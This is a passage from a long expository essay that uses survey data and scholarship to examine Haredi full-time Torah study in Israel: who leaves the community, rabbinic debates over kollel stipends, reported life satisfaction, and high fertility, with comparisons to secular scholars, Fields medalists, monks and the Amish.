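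The marriage market also ranks people on things unrelated to study. A student from Hebron who broke off an engagement told Ynetnews that matchmakers, who had once thought him first-rate, now offered him divorcees, orphans and Sephardi women, all of whom he regarded as inferior matches. Learning is the most honoured measure of a man, but his family, ethnic origin and past conduct affect how much standing it gives him.

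### How many people leave

Some people leave the community. They are hard to count because Israel's census does not identify former Haredim. Researchers at Out for Change, an organisation that supports leavers, used a government survey instead. In most years since 2007, the survey has asked people aged 20 to 64 how religious they are now and how religious their home was when they were 15. The researchers defined leavers as people who grew up in a Haredi home and no longer call themselves Haredi. Tercatin's *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* gives the results from their 2025 report.

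| Year of birth | Share raised Haredi who are no longer Haredi |
|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | about 13% |
| 1962–1981 | about 7.5% |
| 1982–1986 | 8.9% |
| 1987–1991 | 10.3% |
| 1992–1996 | 11.3% |
| 1997–2001 | 12.5% |

Adar Anisman, who heads the organisation's research, attributes the low rates in the middle of the table to the 1970s, when the community closed itself off and leaving became harder. The recent rise is probably real, since most people who leave do so by 25 and the younger groups have had less time to leave. Still, people in their twenties may yet leave or return.

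The Israel Democracy Institute estimated in 2020 that about 53,400 Israelis aged 20 to 64 were former Haredim. According to Ynetnews' *Switching sides*, a Pew survey found that more than 90 percent of Israeli Jews raised Haredi were still Haredi. That is roughly consistent with the table, but Pew interviewed only 591 Jews, and probably fewer than a hundred of them grew up Haredi.

Most leavers remain religious. In the government data, 46 percent call themselves religious and 20 percent traditional-religious, while 18 percent are secular. Anisman concludes that people leave mainly for a different way of life, and less from loss of faith. Many leave between 17 and 25, when yeshivas and matchmakers are ranking them. They may be leaving to escape the ranking, but these are also the ages when they face the draft and when young people anywhere often break with their parents. Students at top yeshivas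 leave too, so failure at study cannot be the only reason.

Former Haredi men with jobs are more likely than men who stayed to work in low-skilled occupations (58 percent compared with 33 percent). Only 10 percent of leavers in the organisation's own survey had lost all contact with their parents, but many can no longer count on their parents for money.

In government data, a quarter of former Haredim reported loneliness, about the same as other Israelis, but in a survey by the organisation Out for Change, three-quarters did. Out for Change surveyed 1,206 people who identified themselves as former Haredim, and it acknowledges that they may not be typical. Leah Bloy, a doctoral researcher at the Hebrew University, suggests instead that the figures differ because people raised Haredi are less willing to admit difficulties to the government.

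### Should every man study?

Orthodox rabbis disagree about whether full-time study is meant for everyone. In June 2026 a reader wrote to Eliezer Melamed, a religious-Zionist rather than Haredi rabbi who heads a yeshiva in the West Bank settlement of Har Bracha. The reader had heard another rabbi preach that any man who could live on a stipend and his wife's work was obliged to study full-time, and that a man should leave kollel to become a teacher only as a last resort. That would put a schoolteacher below a man who only studies.

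Melamed (2026), in *Great is he who benefits from the labor of his own hands*, cited Maimonides' judgment that a scholar who chooses to live on charity "has desecrated God's Name." Melamed conceded that most later authorities allowed communities to support students, because Jewish law had grown too large for anyone to master in his spare time, but he read their permission as covering only men who intend to become rabbis or teachers. Israel Salanter had defended the stipends at the kollel he founded in Kovno on similar grounds, saying that he was training leaders. In Melamed's view, a man who lives on an inheritance, or on money that donors offer unasked, may study all day without disgrace, but he still ranks below one who works and studies at fixed times.

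A week later, in *Between Torah study and the responsibility to earn a living*, Melamed argued that work is valuable even to people who do not need the income. He pointed out that the rabbis of the Talmud had trades, including Hillel, who chopped wood, and Shammai, who was a builder. He also cited an old teaching that a man with nothing to do should cultivate a neglected field, because idleness harms him. This part of Melamed's case would still hold if nobody needed a wage.

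Defenders of the kollel rely on another passage in Maimonides, which says that anyone may devote himself to God as the tribe of Levi did, and that God will provide for him. Daf Aleph's *Re-Examining The Permissibility Of The Kollel System* (2016) sets the two passages side by side. A centre for Jewish law in Lakewood took the second passage to mean that the public should support anyone who accepts such a life, in an answer that the critical blog Rationalist Judaism (2021) reprinted. But a promise that God will provide is not obviously an instruction to the public, and if it were, it would be hard to reconcile with the first passage. The defenders have a stronger case when they rely on the later authorities, but they then have to show that the permission extends to men who will never teach.

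Moshe Hillel Hirsch, a prominent Haredi rabbi, addressed the same question about two years before Melamed's columns. Speaking to working Haredi men around the start of 2024, he argued that ideally every Jew would study full-time. He said that since this is impossible, some part of the people must do it, and that this minority has gathered in Israel. Melamed would select the few by their future jobs, whereas Hirsch treats a whole community in one country as the few, so he can call full-time study a minority calling and still expect it of most of the men around him.

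Hirsch also told the working men that they belonged. According to the blog Haemtza (2024), he wanted others to see them as "Bnei Torah who had to engage in earning a living" (*bnei Torah* are men whose lives centre on Torah). He still classed their work as *bedieved*, acceptable after the fact. In 2023, David Leibel, a Haredi rabbi whose movement for working men is the subject of VINnews' *Working Charedim in Israel* (2026), described work as a legitimate first choice, and some Haredi media attacked him for it. Hirsch's position is easier for the community to accept because it gives working men a place without changing how anyone ranks them.

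Mass study may also harm scholarship. In *When all Haredi boys default to yeshiva study*, Porat and Eliyahu Berkovits contrast today's kollels with the small elite of the old Lithuanian yeshivas. Israel at first exempted 400 students from military service. From the early 1960s, Haredi leaders made the kollel the destination for all men, and Porat and Berkovits believe that teaching sank to the level of the average student. They cite the late Aharon Yehuda Leib Steinman, a leader of the Lithuanian community, who said that yeshivas suited average and above-average men but that "most of these prodigies are lost."

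Poupko, in *The case for mediocre yeshivas*, concedes much of this. He has heard of students at leading American yeshivas who cannot read a page of Talmud. But he thinks a community in which everyone has studied for a few years is better off than one with a few geniuses and widespread ignorance. Neither side measures scholarship, so the evidence that it has declined is anecdotal. The spread of study has probably affected rank, however. When nearly every man studies, studying no longer sets anyone apart, so people pay more attention to which yeshiva a man attended and how brilliant he seems.

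### Secular scholars freed from duties

A few secular institutions also pay people to think, but they are very selective. All Souls College in Oxford has no undergraduates. Each year dozens of recent graduates sit its written examination, and the college usually elects about two of them to seven-year fellowships that require no teaching. Some fellows have used the time for research, and others have gone into law or politics.

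The permanent faculty of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton have no classes to teach. The physicist Richard Feynman, who saw the Institute as a student in the 1940s, thought this harmed them. In his 1985 memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, he described brilliant people who had every opportunity to work but no ideas, and who felt guilty and depressed as a result. He blamed the lack of activity around them, because they had no experimenters to talk to and no students' questions to answer. Feynman liked teaching because it let him feel useful when his research was going badly.

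Feynman was generalising from impressions, and there are strong counterexamples. Chen Ning Yang was at the Institute when he and Tsung-Dao Lee did the work on symmetry in physics that won the 1957 Nobel Prize. But Feynman did identify something that the Institute lacked and the kollel supplies. A kollel scholar has a study partner who expects him every morning, and he can fulfil his duty by studying an old text well, without needing a new idea.

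### What mathematicians do after they win

Feynman worried about freedom from duties. A study of mathematicians gives better evidence on what happens when scholars no longer need to prove themselves. The Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, goes every four years to two to four people aged 40 or under. It comes with only about $15,000, but its prestige brings job offers and research money.

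*Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared 47 Fields medalists with mathematicians who could plausibly have won. To form the comparison group, Borjas and Doran took 86 winners of six other major prizes and kept the 43 whose papers from their years of eligibility had the most citations per year. Some deserving candidates missed the medal by chance. Oded Schramm, for example, was born three weeks too early to qualify in 2002.

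Up to the age of 39, the medal winners and the comparison group both published about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, the winners published about 1.4 fewer papers a year than the comparison predicts, a fall of 24 percent. Other versions of the analysis put the fall between 0.9 and 1.4 papers, or roughly a fifth. The winners also wrote fewer very highly cited papers and took on slightly fewer doctoral students.

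About half of the fall in the winners' output came from their moving into new fields. Before the medal, roughly 5 percent of each group's papers were far from the fields in which their authors had made their names. Afterwards the share rose to 25 percent among the winners and 10 percent among those who did not win. Borjas and Doran estimate that the medal raised the chance of such a paper by 15 percentage points, and that each one took about 0.2 years longer to prepare. For a winner who writes four papers a year, that means 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 more papers in new fields each year, which add 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years of preparation, or 12 percent of the winner's time.

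A drop in papers is therefore not entirely a loss. Stephen Smale won the Fields Medal for work in topology and went on to help build the mathematics of chaos theory. Borjas and Doran suggest that the other half of the drop may come from winners taking more leisure, as economists expect of people who become richer. But they did not measure leisure, and invitations to lecture and sit on committees would also reduce output.

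The comparison group may also exaggerate the winners' decline. Two of the six prizes used to choose it, the Abel and the Wolf, usually honour people late in their careers, so some of its members are there because they stayed productive. But Borjas and Doran got similar results when they left out everyone who had won either prize, which makes this less likely.

The effect may not extend to other fields. A study of the John Bates Clark Medal in economics found that winners published more afterwards. Borjas and Doran suggest that the medal's committee may favour economists who already have promising work under way. They add that a prize can bring funding, which matters more in fields where research is expensive.

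After winning the medal, Fields medalists kept their jobs and their talent but had a rank nobody could take away. They did less of the work that had earned it and more of what interested them. A Haredi scholar's standing is never that secure. His own marriage ends one competition for standing in his early twenties, but he needs the community's trust again when his children marry, as Berman pointed out in explaining study as a costly signal.

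### Where the competition goes

Ranking by learning moves competition out of the labour market and into yeshiva admissions and marriage, where families still pay large sums for position. It removes some rivalry over income and possessions, and it rewards a skill that men can practise all their lives. But it leaves people who do badly with fewer alternatives. A graduate who fails the All Souls examination can become a respected doctor or civil servant, while a Lithuanian man with no gift for Talmud has almost no other way to earn respect without leaving his community.

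In *The Bourgeoisie Will Change Haredism*, the Haredi rabbi and editor Yehoshua Pfeffer says he thinks a whole society cannot be an elite. He would keep excellence in study as the ideal but make room for men who do not achieve it. These men would be more comfortable than they are now, but they would still rank below the scholars unless the community also honoured something else they do well.

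## Are full-time scholars more content than others, and is study the reason?

Haredim are poorer than other Israeli Jews and compete hard for rank, but they report more satisfaction with their lives in government surveys. In 2016, 98 percent said they were satisfied. Harari's claim that Haredi men have found contentment without jobs relies on answers like these. But that figure covers all Haredi adults, including working men and the women whose wages support the scholars. Study can be the reason only if the scholars are more content than the Haredim who do not study.

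### The survey behind the 98 percent

The figure comes from the Social Survey, which Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics has carried out every year since 2002. *Ultra-Orthodox Employment* (Cohen and Malach, 2017) puts the sample at 7,500 people aged 20 and over. Interviewers ask them at home, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life?" The possible answers are "very satisfied," "satisfied," "not so satisfied" and "not satisfied at all." Respondents classify themselves as Haredi or not.

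Kasir and Romanov (2018), in *Quality of Life Among Israel's Population Groups*, report that 98 percent of Haredim gave one of the two positive answers in 2016, compared with 90 percent of other Jews and 81 percent of Arabs. Haredi men and women gave almost identical answers. The Haredi figure is higher than that of the most satisfied countries in the World Values Survey (Denmark, Switzerland and Sweden), which reach 96 percent.

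An average round of the survey includes only about 450 Haredim, so 98 percent means that nine or ten people said they were dissatisfied. Combining the two positive answers hides most of the difference between groups, because nine in ten other Jews are satisfied too. The groups differ more in the share who choose "very satisfied", which in 2012 was 66 percent among Haredim, 41 percent among religious Jews, 31 percent among traditional Jews and 30 percent among secular Jews, according to The Jerusalem Post.

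In 2021 the bureau asked a wider set of questions about wellbeing, including one on life satisfaction, rated from 1 to 10. The table combines those answers, as Cahaner and Malach report them, with some from 2016 and 2024.

| Answer | Year | Haredim | Other Jews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied or very satisfied with life | 2016 | 98% | 90% |
| Highest rating for life satisfaction | 2021 | 61% | 24% |
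| Emotional and mental state "very good" | 2021 | 82% | 58% |
| Satisfied with personal relationships | 2021 | 51% | 32% |
| Lonely often or sometimes | 2016 | 11% | 23% |
| Lonely at any frequency | 2021 | 18% | 32% |
| Depressed at any frequency | 2021 | 29% | 45% |
| Difficulty covering household expenses | 2021 | 47% | 36% |
| Satisfied with economic situation | 2024 | about 25% | about 25% |

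The two rows on loneliness use different cut-offs, so they do not show that loneliness rose between 2016 and 2021.

Answers about money are harder to interpret. Mishpacha's *Happy with Their Lot*, an article in a Haredi magazine about Kasir and Romanov's study, reported that 71 percent of Haredim were satisfied with their economic situation, compared with 63 percent of Jews in general. The 2024 figure of a quarter is so much lower that it probably counts only the most positive answers. In both sets of figures, Haredim are at least as satisfied as other Jews, although their income per person is about half as high.

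None of these questions directly measures whether people trust others to help them. The closest evidence is that most Haredim would turn to their families to meet an unexpected expense, whereas most other Jews think they could manage alone. That difference reflects how much Haredim depend on help as well as how much they trust it.

The Jewish Chronicle's *91% of Israelis are satisfied with their lives, survey shows* (2025) reports that 92 percent of Jews and 86 percent of Arabs were satisfied in 2024. These figures don't separate Haredim from other Jews, so the 2021 answers remain more useful for comparing Haredim with others.

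### How much of the gap is age?

Haredi adults are on average much younger than other Jewish adults, and young people in Israel are less lonely and more satisfied than older people, so age accounts for part of any gap between the groups. In 2016, 7 percent of Haredim aged 20 to 44 were lonely, compared with 20 percent of other Jews of that age. Among people aged 45 to 64, the figures were 19 and 24 percent. The sample contains few Haredim in the older group, so the five-point difference there could be due to chance.

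Hopes about money follow a similar pattern. Kasir and Romanov found that 64 percent of Haredim expected their finances to improve, compared with 45 percent of other Jews. Among people aged 20 to 44, however, the shares were almost equal, at 71 and 69 percent. Among older people, Haredim were more hopeful than other Jews.

Age explains much less of the gap in life satisfaction. In *Does the association between children and happiness vary by level of religiosity?*, Schellekens (2019) pooled the surveys from 2002 to 2016 and scored the four answers from 1 to 4. Haredim averaged 3.58, religious Jews 3.27 and secular Jews 3.13. Among people of the same age, health, income, education, marital status, employment and number of children, Haredim still scored 0.25 to 0.40 points higher than secular and traditional Jews. For comparison, unemployment lowered an Israeli's score by 0.16, and being in good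 rather than very good health lowered it by 0.29.

### Do Haredim feel obliged to say they are satisfied?

Gilad Malach, who co-writes the yearbook that published the 2021 answers, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2020 that Haredim feel obliged to call themselves satisfied. According to The Jewish Press (2015), researchers at the Taub Center, an Israeli social policy institute, similarly thought that Haredi society discourages complaining, especially to a secular survey.

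Kasir and Romanov believe the high figures, but they also give a reason for the norm of saying one is content. Haredi leaders often repeat a passage from the Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud, that praises a scholar's life of bread, salt and water. A man who tells an interviewer that he is unhappy with such a life therefore admits that he falls short of the ideal.

One set of answers supports Malach's suspicion. When the bureau asks Haredim whether their lives will get better, almost 100 percent say yes every year, so Kasir and Romanov left the question out of their index. People who believe that God looks after them have a duty to be hopeful, and the answer may reflect that duty more than their mood. The two surveys of former Haredim, which gave conflicting results on loneliness, also point to underreporting.

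But Haredim do not answer every question cheerfully. Nearly half said they had trouble covering their expenses, and 29 percent said they felt depressed at least some of the time. In 2016, 32 percent said they had experienced religious discrimination in the previous year, compared with 3 percent of other Jews. These answers are not a perfect test of candour, because people in a Haredi neighbourhood can respectably complain about poverty and hostile outsiders but not express regret about their own way of life.

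Yeshiva students are more openly critical. In the Israel Democracy Institute's survey of unmarried students, only about half were very satisfied with their yeshiva, and 27 percent said they had difficulties with their studies. They told outside researchers this even though study is the most honoured activity in their community. Their answers vary much more than the 98 percent suggests.

Malach's objection could account for the whole gap on the 2016 question but probably not on the 2021 one. The eight-point gap in 2016 would disappear if one in twelve of the satisfied Haredim were overstating their satisfaction, which is easy to believe. The 2021 gap would disappear only if three in five of the Haredim who gave their lives the highest rating were overstating their satisfaction.

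### Evidence from health and war

Life expectancy is a check on what people tell interviewers about their contentment. The Taub Center found that Jews in Haredi cities have a longer life expectancy than other Israelis, although poor people in most countries die younger. This makes it unlikely that Haredim are hiding widespread misery of a kind that damages health. But long life also depends on diet, smoking and care from relatives, and a comparison between cities does not separate scholars from the working men and women in the same cities.

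Medical records would be a less reliable check, because Haredim use some kinds of care less. In 2010, 49 percent of Haredi women over 40 had had a mammogram, compared with 75 percent of other Jewish women. Among men over 50, 23 percent of Haredim had been screened for prostate cancer, compared with 41 percent of other Jews. Fewer tests lead to fewer diagnoses, even if people are no healthier. The problem is probably worse for mental illness, because parents looking for a match ask about the other family's history, and a diagnosis can hurt the marriage prospects of every child in the family.

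Suicide rates have the same weakness. Death certificates do not record how religious a person was, so researchers have to infer it from the neighbourhood or the family. Jewish law traditionally withholds some mourning rites after a suicide, which gives relatives a reason to describe the death as an accident. A low recorded suicide rate among Haredim would therefore be weak evidence that they are content.

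Researchers also compared groups in Israel after the war began in October 2023. A study described in The Jewish Chronicle found that Haredim were the least stressed group in the country, and its lead researcher credited their community networks and faith. *A new study examined Israeli resilience after October 7*, an article on the Haredi news site ch10.co.il, described a different study in which about a third of the participants were Haredi. Most groups reported more distress than is normal in Israel, and Haredim reported significantly less distress than the other groups.

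Both studies used questionnaires, so Malach's objection applies to them as well. Haredim were also less exposed to the war, because few of them serve in the military. According to Ynet's *The mental toll of war on Israelis*, 52 percent of the partners of reserve soldiers said their children's mental wellbeing had worsened.

The same report shows that life satisfaction can hold steady while people feel much worse. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Israelis who felt depressed rose from 25.5 to 33.9 percent and the share under stress rose from 58 to 68 percent, but life satisfaction stayed at 91 percent. People seem to answer the satisfaction question by judging their family, home and prospects as a whole, and that judgment can stay favorable through a very bad year. A scholar may therefore report being satisfied with his life and still find his days tedious.

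### Scholars and Haredim who work

The most useful comparison would be between kollel men and working Haredi men of the same age and with the same number of children. Neither Schellekens nor Kasir and Romanov make this comparison. Schellekens controls for employment, but his model assumes that being Haredi adds the same amount to a man's score whether he studies or works.

The bureau's data would allow a rough comparison of Haredi men who had jobs with those who did not. The surveys from 2002 to 2016 include about 6,700 Haredim, of whom perhaps 3,000 are men, and they record each person's sex, religious identity and employment. Most of the men without jobs are probably scholars, since Haredi men aged 35 to 44 who were out of work in 2016 averaged 26 years of schooling.

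Comparing students with workers would still be difficult because some students also work. Registered yeshiva students promise the state not to work before they turn 22, but The Media Line reported that 20 percent of 18-year-olds and 36 percent of 21-year-olds among them had a job at some point in the year. Men who enjoy study are also more likely to stay in the kollel, so even a clear difference in satisfaction would not prove that study had caused it.

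The published figures limit how much satisfaction can differ between Haredi scholars and Haredi workers. About 97 percent of Haredi men were satisfied in 2016, and roughly half had jobs. If all the dissatisfied men were workers, they would make up about 6 percent of workers, and 94 percent of workers would still be satisfied, compared with 90 percent of other Jews. The true figure could be a few points lower because the sample is small. Even so, a Haredi man does not need to study full-time to say that he is satisfied with his life. Scholars might still be "very satisfied" more often than workers, which this calculation cannot show.

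Haredi women are the other large group who do not study full-time. Most of them have jobs, yet in 2016 they were as satisfied as the men. They were slightly lonelier (13 percent compared with 9 percent), but women were also lonelier than men among other Jews and Arabs. If studying were the main source of Haredi contentment, the men should be much more satisfied than the women. A wife may draw satisfaction from her husband's learning because she regards it as partly her own achievement, but that satisfaction would come from belonging to a scholar's family rather than from studying.

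Religious Jews who are not Haredi mostly serve in the army and hold jobs. In Schellekens' results, they are more satisfied than secular and traditional Jews in similar circumstances, and at most family sizes their margin is about a third as large as the Haredi one. Religious belief or congregational life may explain that third of the Haredi margin, because religious Jews share both with Haredim. The other two-thirds needs an explanation particular to Haredim, which could be their study, their closer community or a stronger duty to sound content.

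The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs' *2019 Quality of Life Index* attributes Haredi contentment to a life of Torah study and observance, together with community and good health, but does not separate their effects. Kasir and Romanov put more weight on community. Arab families in Israel are also large and often poor, but Arabs are two and a half times as likely as Haredim to be lonely. In 2009 about two-thirds of Haredim met a family member from another household every week, compared with 73 percent of other Jews and 81 percent of Arabs, but Haredim also have a dense network of neighbours, charities and rabbis to turn to. The comparison with Arabs supports the community explanation but does not prove it, because Arabs in Israel face other disadvantages that could make them lonelier.

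Most likely, Haredi contentment comes mainly from the community and its faith, and working men and women share in it. Study may still matter indirectly, because the community built its schools, marriages and charities around the scholar, and nobody knows whether they would survive if most men stopped studying.

The yeshiva survey suggests that study affects students unequally. In mainstream yeshivas, 58 percent of students were very satisfied with their yeshiva and 21 percent had difficulties. In the soft yeshivas, where study is lighter, only 36 percent were very satisfied and 55 percent had difficulties. These students are single and aged 17 to 23, and most cannot leave without facing the draft, so they may be less content than the older men who chose to stay. For students who lack the aptitude, full-time study seems to be a burden that the rest of Haredi life has to make up for.

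### Monks and nuns in Germany and Austria

Catholic monasteries offer another test of ordered communal life, this time without marriage or children. The demographer Marc Luy began his Cloister Study to find out why women outlive men. Monks and nuns have similar timetables, food and housing, so any remaining gap in lifespan would probably be biological. Luy took dates of birth, entry and death from the records of religious orders in Bavaria and compared their members' death rates with those of the German population. He later extended the study to Austria and to members' health.

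The nuns lived about as long as other women, but the monks lived longer than other men, so the gap between the sexes was much smaller than in the general population. Luy concluded that men's shorter lives are mostly due to how they live and work, and only in small part to biology.

If a shared timetable and close company lengthened life by themselves, the nuns should have gained years as well. The monks probably gained them by avoiding things that kill other men early, such as dangerous jobs and heavy smoking. Orders also prefer healthy recruits, which would make both monks and nuns look healthier than the general population. The study does show that men can live long lives without a career, a wage or a wife, even though married men usually outlive single ones.

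Monks and nuns resemble people in a post-labor economy in one respect, because their order guarantees them food, housing and care in old age. A kollel family has no such guarantee and often lives on loans. But most monks and nuns work in schools, hospitals, farms or offices, so a study of them is not evidence about life without work. Their long lives also do not show that they are content.

### Which benefits of a job the kollel supplies

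Haredi life as a whole seems to satisfy people, but this doesn't show what the kollel itself provides. One way to check is to use Jahoda's list of five latent benefits of employment.

The evidence is best for the structure that study gives to time. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Workforce Participation of Haredi Yeshiva Students Under the Exemption Age*, a yeshiva student who wants to defer his military service signs a declaration that commits him to 45 hours a week. Some men do not keep to these hours, as the students with undeclared jobs show, but a man who attends has a full timetable, unlike the unemployed men of Marienthal.

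Men in kollel study in pairs, so they also have regular contact with people outside their families. In 2016, 9 percent of Haredi men were lonely, compared with 19 percent of other Jewish men. But Haredi women, who do not study in pairs, were also about half as likely to be lonely as other Jewish women. This suggests that men in kollel would probably have plenty of company without it.

It supplies status unevenly, because the marriage market rewards gifted students far more than average ones.

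Regular activity is harder to judge, because students can attend without making much effort. In an Israel Democracy Institute study, some yeshiva students complained that the material was monotonous. The study attributed much of their lack of motivation to the yeshivas, most of which set no detailed targets and give no formal feedback, and it recommended moderate testing. Students with a demanding study partner get feedback every few minutes, but two bored partners may give each other none. The survey did not include married men, so it is unclear whether those who stay for decades avoid this problem or get used to it.

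Haredim would name shared purpose first among the benefits, but it is the one with the least direct evidence. The bureau does not ask scholars whether they feel, day to day, that their study serves the Jewish people. Students' expectations suggest that this purpose does not keep everyone in full-time study for life. In mainstream yeshivas, 52 percent thought that most of their friends would not stay in full-time study for many years after marrying. Of all the students in the survey, 84 percent wanted information about jobs and training.

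## Why do Haredi scholars have so many children?

Most men in a kollel are fathers, and their families are far larger than is usual in a rich country. According to Cahaner and Malach, the total fertility rate of Haredi women in Israel was 6.5 children in 2021–2023, compared with 2.2 for other Jewish women. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if birth rates at each age stayed as they were in that period. The Haredi rate has fallen from 7.5 in 2003–2005, but it is still as high as that of any country.

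Haredi scholars may have many children because they have no jobs, in which case birth rates might rise wherever machines took over paid work. But Haredim also marry young, obey a religious duty to have children, receive state support and live among neighbours who admire large families, and any of these could help explain their high birth rate.

### Why the estimates differ

The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs reports a lower fertility rate. Its *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2024* gives 6.1 (Regev and Miletzky, 2024). *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, published under the institute's new name, the Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy, gives 6.2 for 2023 (Regev and Miletzky, 2025).

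The institute estimates that there are about 1.31 million Haredim, compared with the 1.45 million that Cahaner and Malach report. The gap comes from the method. Official estimates rest on surveys, whereas the institute uses government records on the whole population. Those records do not list who is Haredi, so an algorithm infers it from clues such as schools and neighbourhoods.

The use of complete birth records is a likelier explanation for the lower rate than the smaller population alone. A stricter definition would probably exclude people on the edge of the community, who tend to have fewer children, and so raise the average. Haredim 10's *The increase in the employment rate of ultra-Orthodox women* reports that Gabriel Gordon of the Israel Democracy Institute also used the full Population Registry and found about 6 births per woman. The true rate is therefore probably nearer 6 than 6.5.

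Both institutes agree that the rate fell after the early 2000s and has since levelled off. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2023* (2023) gave 6.4 for 2020–2022, slightly below the institute's latest figure. Regev and Miletzky find no change between 2020 and 2023.

### Large families are partly recent

The commandment to "be fruitful and multiply" is ancient, but Haredi families in Israel were much smaller in the 1950s. The table shows births per woman in the three main streams, as Regev and Miletzky calculate them.

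| Stream | 1955 | Peak in the early 2000s | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 3.7 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Hasidic | 4.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Sephardi | about 7 | 6.9 | 5.3 |

The Lithuanian and Hasidic fertility rates roughly doubled in less than fifty years. The Sephardi rate dropped to 4.9 in the 1970s, as it did among other Jews from Arab countries, then rose again as Sephardi Haredim built their own institutions. A constant religious duty cannot explain these changes, but it may explain why Haredim responded to new conditions by having more children, when most people who became richer and healthier in the same decades had fewer.

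### Haredim in the United States

American data allow a comparison with a community that has the same beliefs but much less state support for study. The US census does not ask about religion, so *Ultra-Orthodox fertility and marriage in the United States* (Stone, 2023) identifies Haredim by language. Each year the American Community Survey asks about three million people which language they speak at home and whether they have had a child in the past twelve months. Nearly all Yiddish speakers under 50 are Haredi, and Stone pooled data on about 6,000 Yiddish-speaking women under 50 from the 2000 to 2021 surveys.

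Of the 995 women aged 20 to 24, 322 had given birth in the past year, a rate of 0.32. The rates for the next three age groups were 0.33, 0.33 and 0.26, and the rates for teenagers and women over 40 were much lower. The rates for all seven age groups add up to 1.42. Each group covers five years, so the total is 5 × 1.42 = 7.1 births per woman. That figure gives every respondent equal weight. Stone's estimate is 6.6 with the survey's weights, which correct for over- or underrepresented groups.

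Other evidence also points to high Haredi fertility. The 92 Haredi women over 30 in two Pew surveys had 6.1 children on average, and estimates for Britain range from 6 to 7. Yiddish-speaking Haredim in the United States are mostly Hasidic, because many other American Haredim speak English at home, so their closest Israeli comparison is the Hasidic rate of 7.0 children per woman.

*Fertility and nuptiality of Ultra-Orthodox Jews in the United States* (Stone, 2024) reports that the American Haredi fertility rate was slightly higher in 2010–2021 than in the previous decade, while the Israeli rate was falling. Estimates for single years range from 4 to 10, so only the averages over long periods are reliable.

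### How much early marriage explains

Yiddish-speaking brides in the American survey married at 21 on average, compared with 28.5 for American brides in general. At about 0.33 births a year, a Yiddish-speaking woman would have around 2.5 children in those seven and a half years. The remaining four or so of her 6.6 births are still twice as many as the average American woman has in her lifetime. Early marriage therefore explains much of the difference, but Haredi couples also have children faster than other married couples and continue having them for longer.

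Nearly all Haredim also marry. In Israel in 2024, only 5 percent of those aged 30 to 34 had never married, compared with 27 percent of other Jews. But the share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 who are married fell from 46 percent in 2014 to about 35 percent in 2024. Regev and Miletzky suggest that young women now wait to marry until they have qualified for better jobs, since they will support the family at first.

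Haredi couples seem to exercise some control over births. Surveys find that many Haredi women have used contraception, which rabbis permit in some circumstances. Stone compared the Yiddish-speaking wives with women in Canada between 1700 and 1730, who had no modern contraception. The Yiddish speakers' birth rate was 14 percent lower at ages 20 to 24 and 37 percent lower at 35 to 39, as expected if couples space births or stop at some point. But the result depends on the comparison population. In a later exchange about the study, Stone put the total for Yiddish-speaking wives at 8.2 births, not far below the 8.9 for married women in rural Niger in 1992.

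This matters for the economic explanations. Money can change the number of children only if couples have some choice about it.

### Berman's argument about wages

Raising a child takes time as well as money. When women's wages rise, mothers give up more income for each hour at home, and in most countries families have become smaller. Berman argues that religious prohibitions weaken this effect by making wages worth less to mothers, who then give up less by having another child. State subsidies let the community make its prohibitions stricter without losing members, so they may raise births even if parents receive nothing for an additional child.

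Berman's main evidence is again the comparison between Sephardi and Ashkenazi Haredim after the rise of Shas. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, births per Sephardi Haredi woman rose from 4.57 to 6.57. They rose by 0.71 among Ashkenazi Haredim, whose funding grew less. The difference of 1.29 children is large, but the sample was small and chance remains a plausible explanation (one-tailed p = 0.03). Higher child allowances cannot explain the rise, because Muslim families received them too and their birth rate fell.

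The religious revival that Shas brought is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Sephardi families who adopted Ashkenazi study customs may also have adopted the Ashkenazi ideal of family size. The later decline fits either explanation. Since 2003 the Sephardi rate has fallen by 1.6 births, twice as much as the Lithuanian or Hasidic rate.

Women's employment is a bigger problem for the theory. According to the theory, prohibitions should have slowed women's entry into paid work, yet since 2002 Haredi women's employment has risen almost to the level of other Jewish women's. Births fell over the same period, and Gordon names women's work as one cause, as do Regev and Miletzky. But Haredi women still have nearly three times as many children as other Jewish women. Because they earn less, they give up less pay for each hour they spend with their children, but that difference is too small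 to account for four extra children.

### The Amish and high school

The Amish are a Christian group in North America who restrict cars, telephones and other modern technology. Most Amish men work on farms or in trades, and nobody pays them to study. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We’re All Amish?* (2018) gives a rate of about 6 or 7 births per woman in 2001–2015 among Americans who speak Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of the Amish. The rate was highest in homes without a phone.

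Amish children leave school at about 14. Some states prosecuted the parents until 1972, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to high school. The ruling allows a test of Berman's theory because it made the Amish ban on high school much easier to enforce without giving the Amish any money. People without a high school education earn less outside the community, so they give up less income when they spend time on children. The lost schooling is also a sacrifice, which should put off people who are not committed.

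Economic research that treats the ruling as an outside shock supports both predictions. The limit on schooling helped the Amish exclude people who took little part in religious life, lowered the value of members' time in paid work, and raised fertility.

The Amish evidence separates the effects of prohibition and subsidy better than the Israeli evidence does. But Amish families were already large before the 1972 ruling, so it can explain only some of their size. The ruling also gave the Amish a public victory over the state, which may have strengthened their commitment to their way of life, including large families.

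### What child allowances do

The best evidence on subsidies comes from Israel's monthly child allowances. In *Do Financial Incentives Affect Fertility?* (2007), Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov followed married women under 45 with at least two children from 1999 to 2005. They matched birth records with data on income and education, and used the children's schools to infer how religious each family was.

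Families with more children always received more in child allowances, so simply comparing families would confuse cause and effect. Cohen and colleagues compared women who had the same number of children in different years. Allowances for fifth and later children rose by at least a third in late 2000. In June 2003 the government unexpectedly cut the payment for every later child to the level of the first two.

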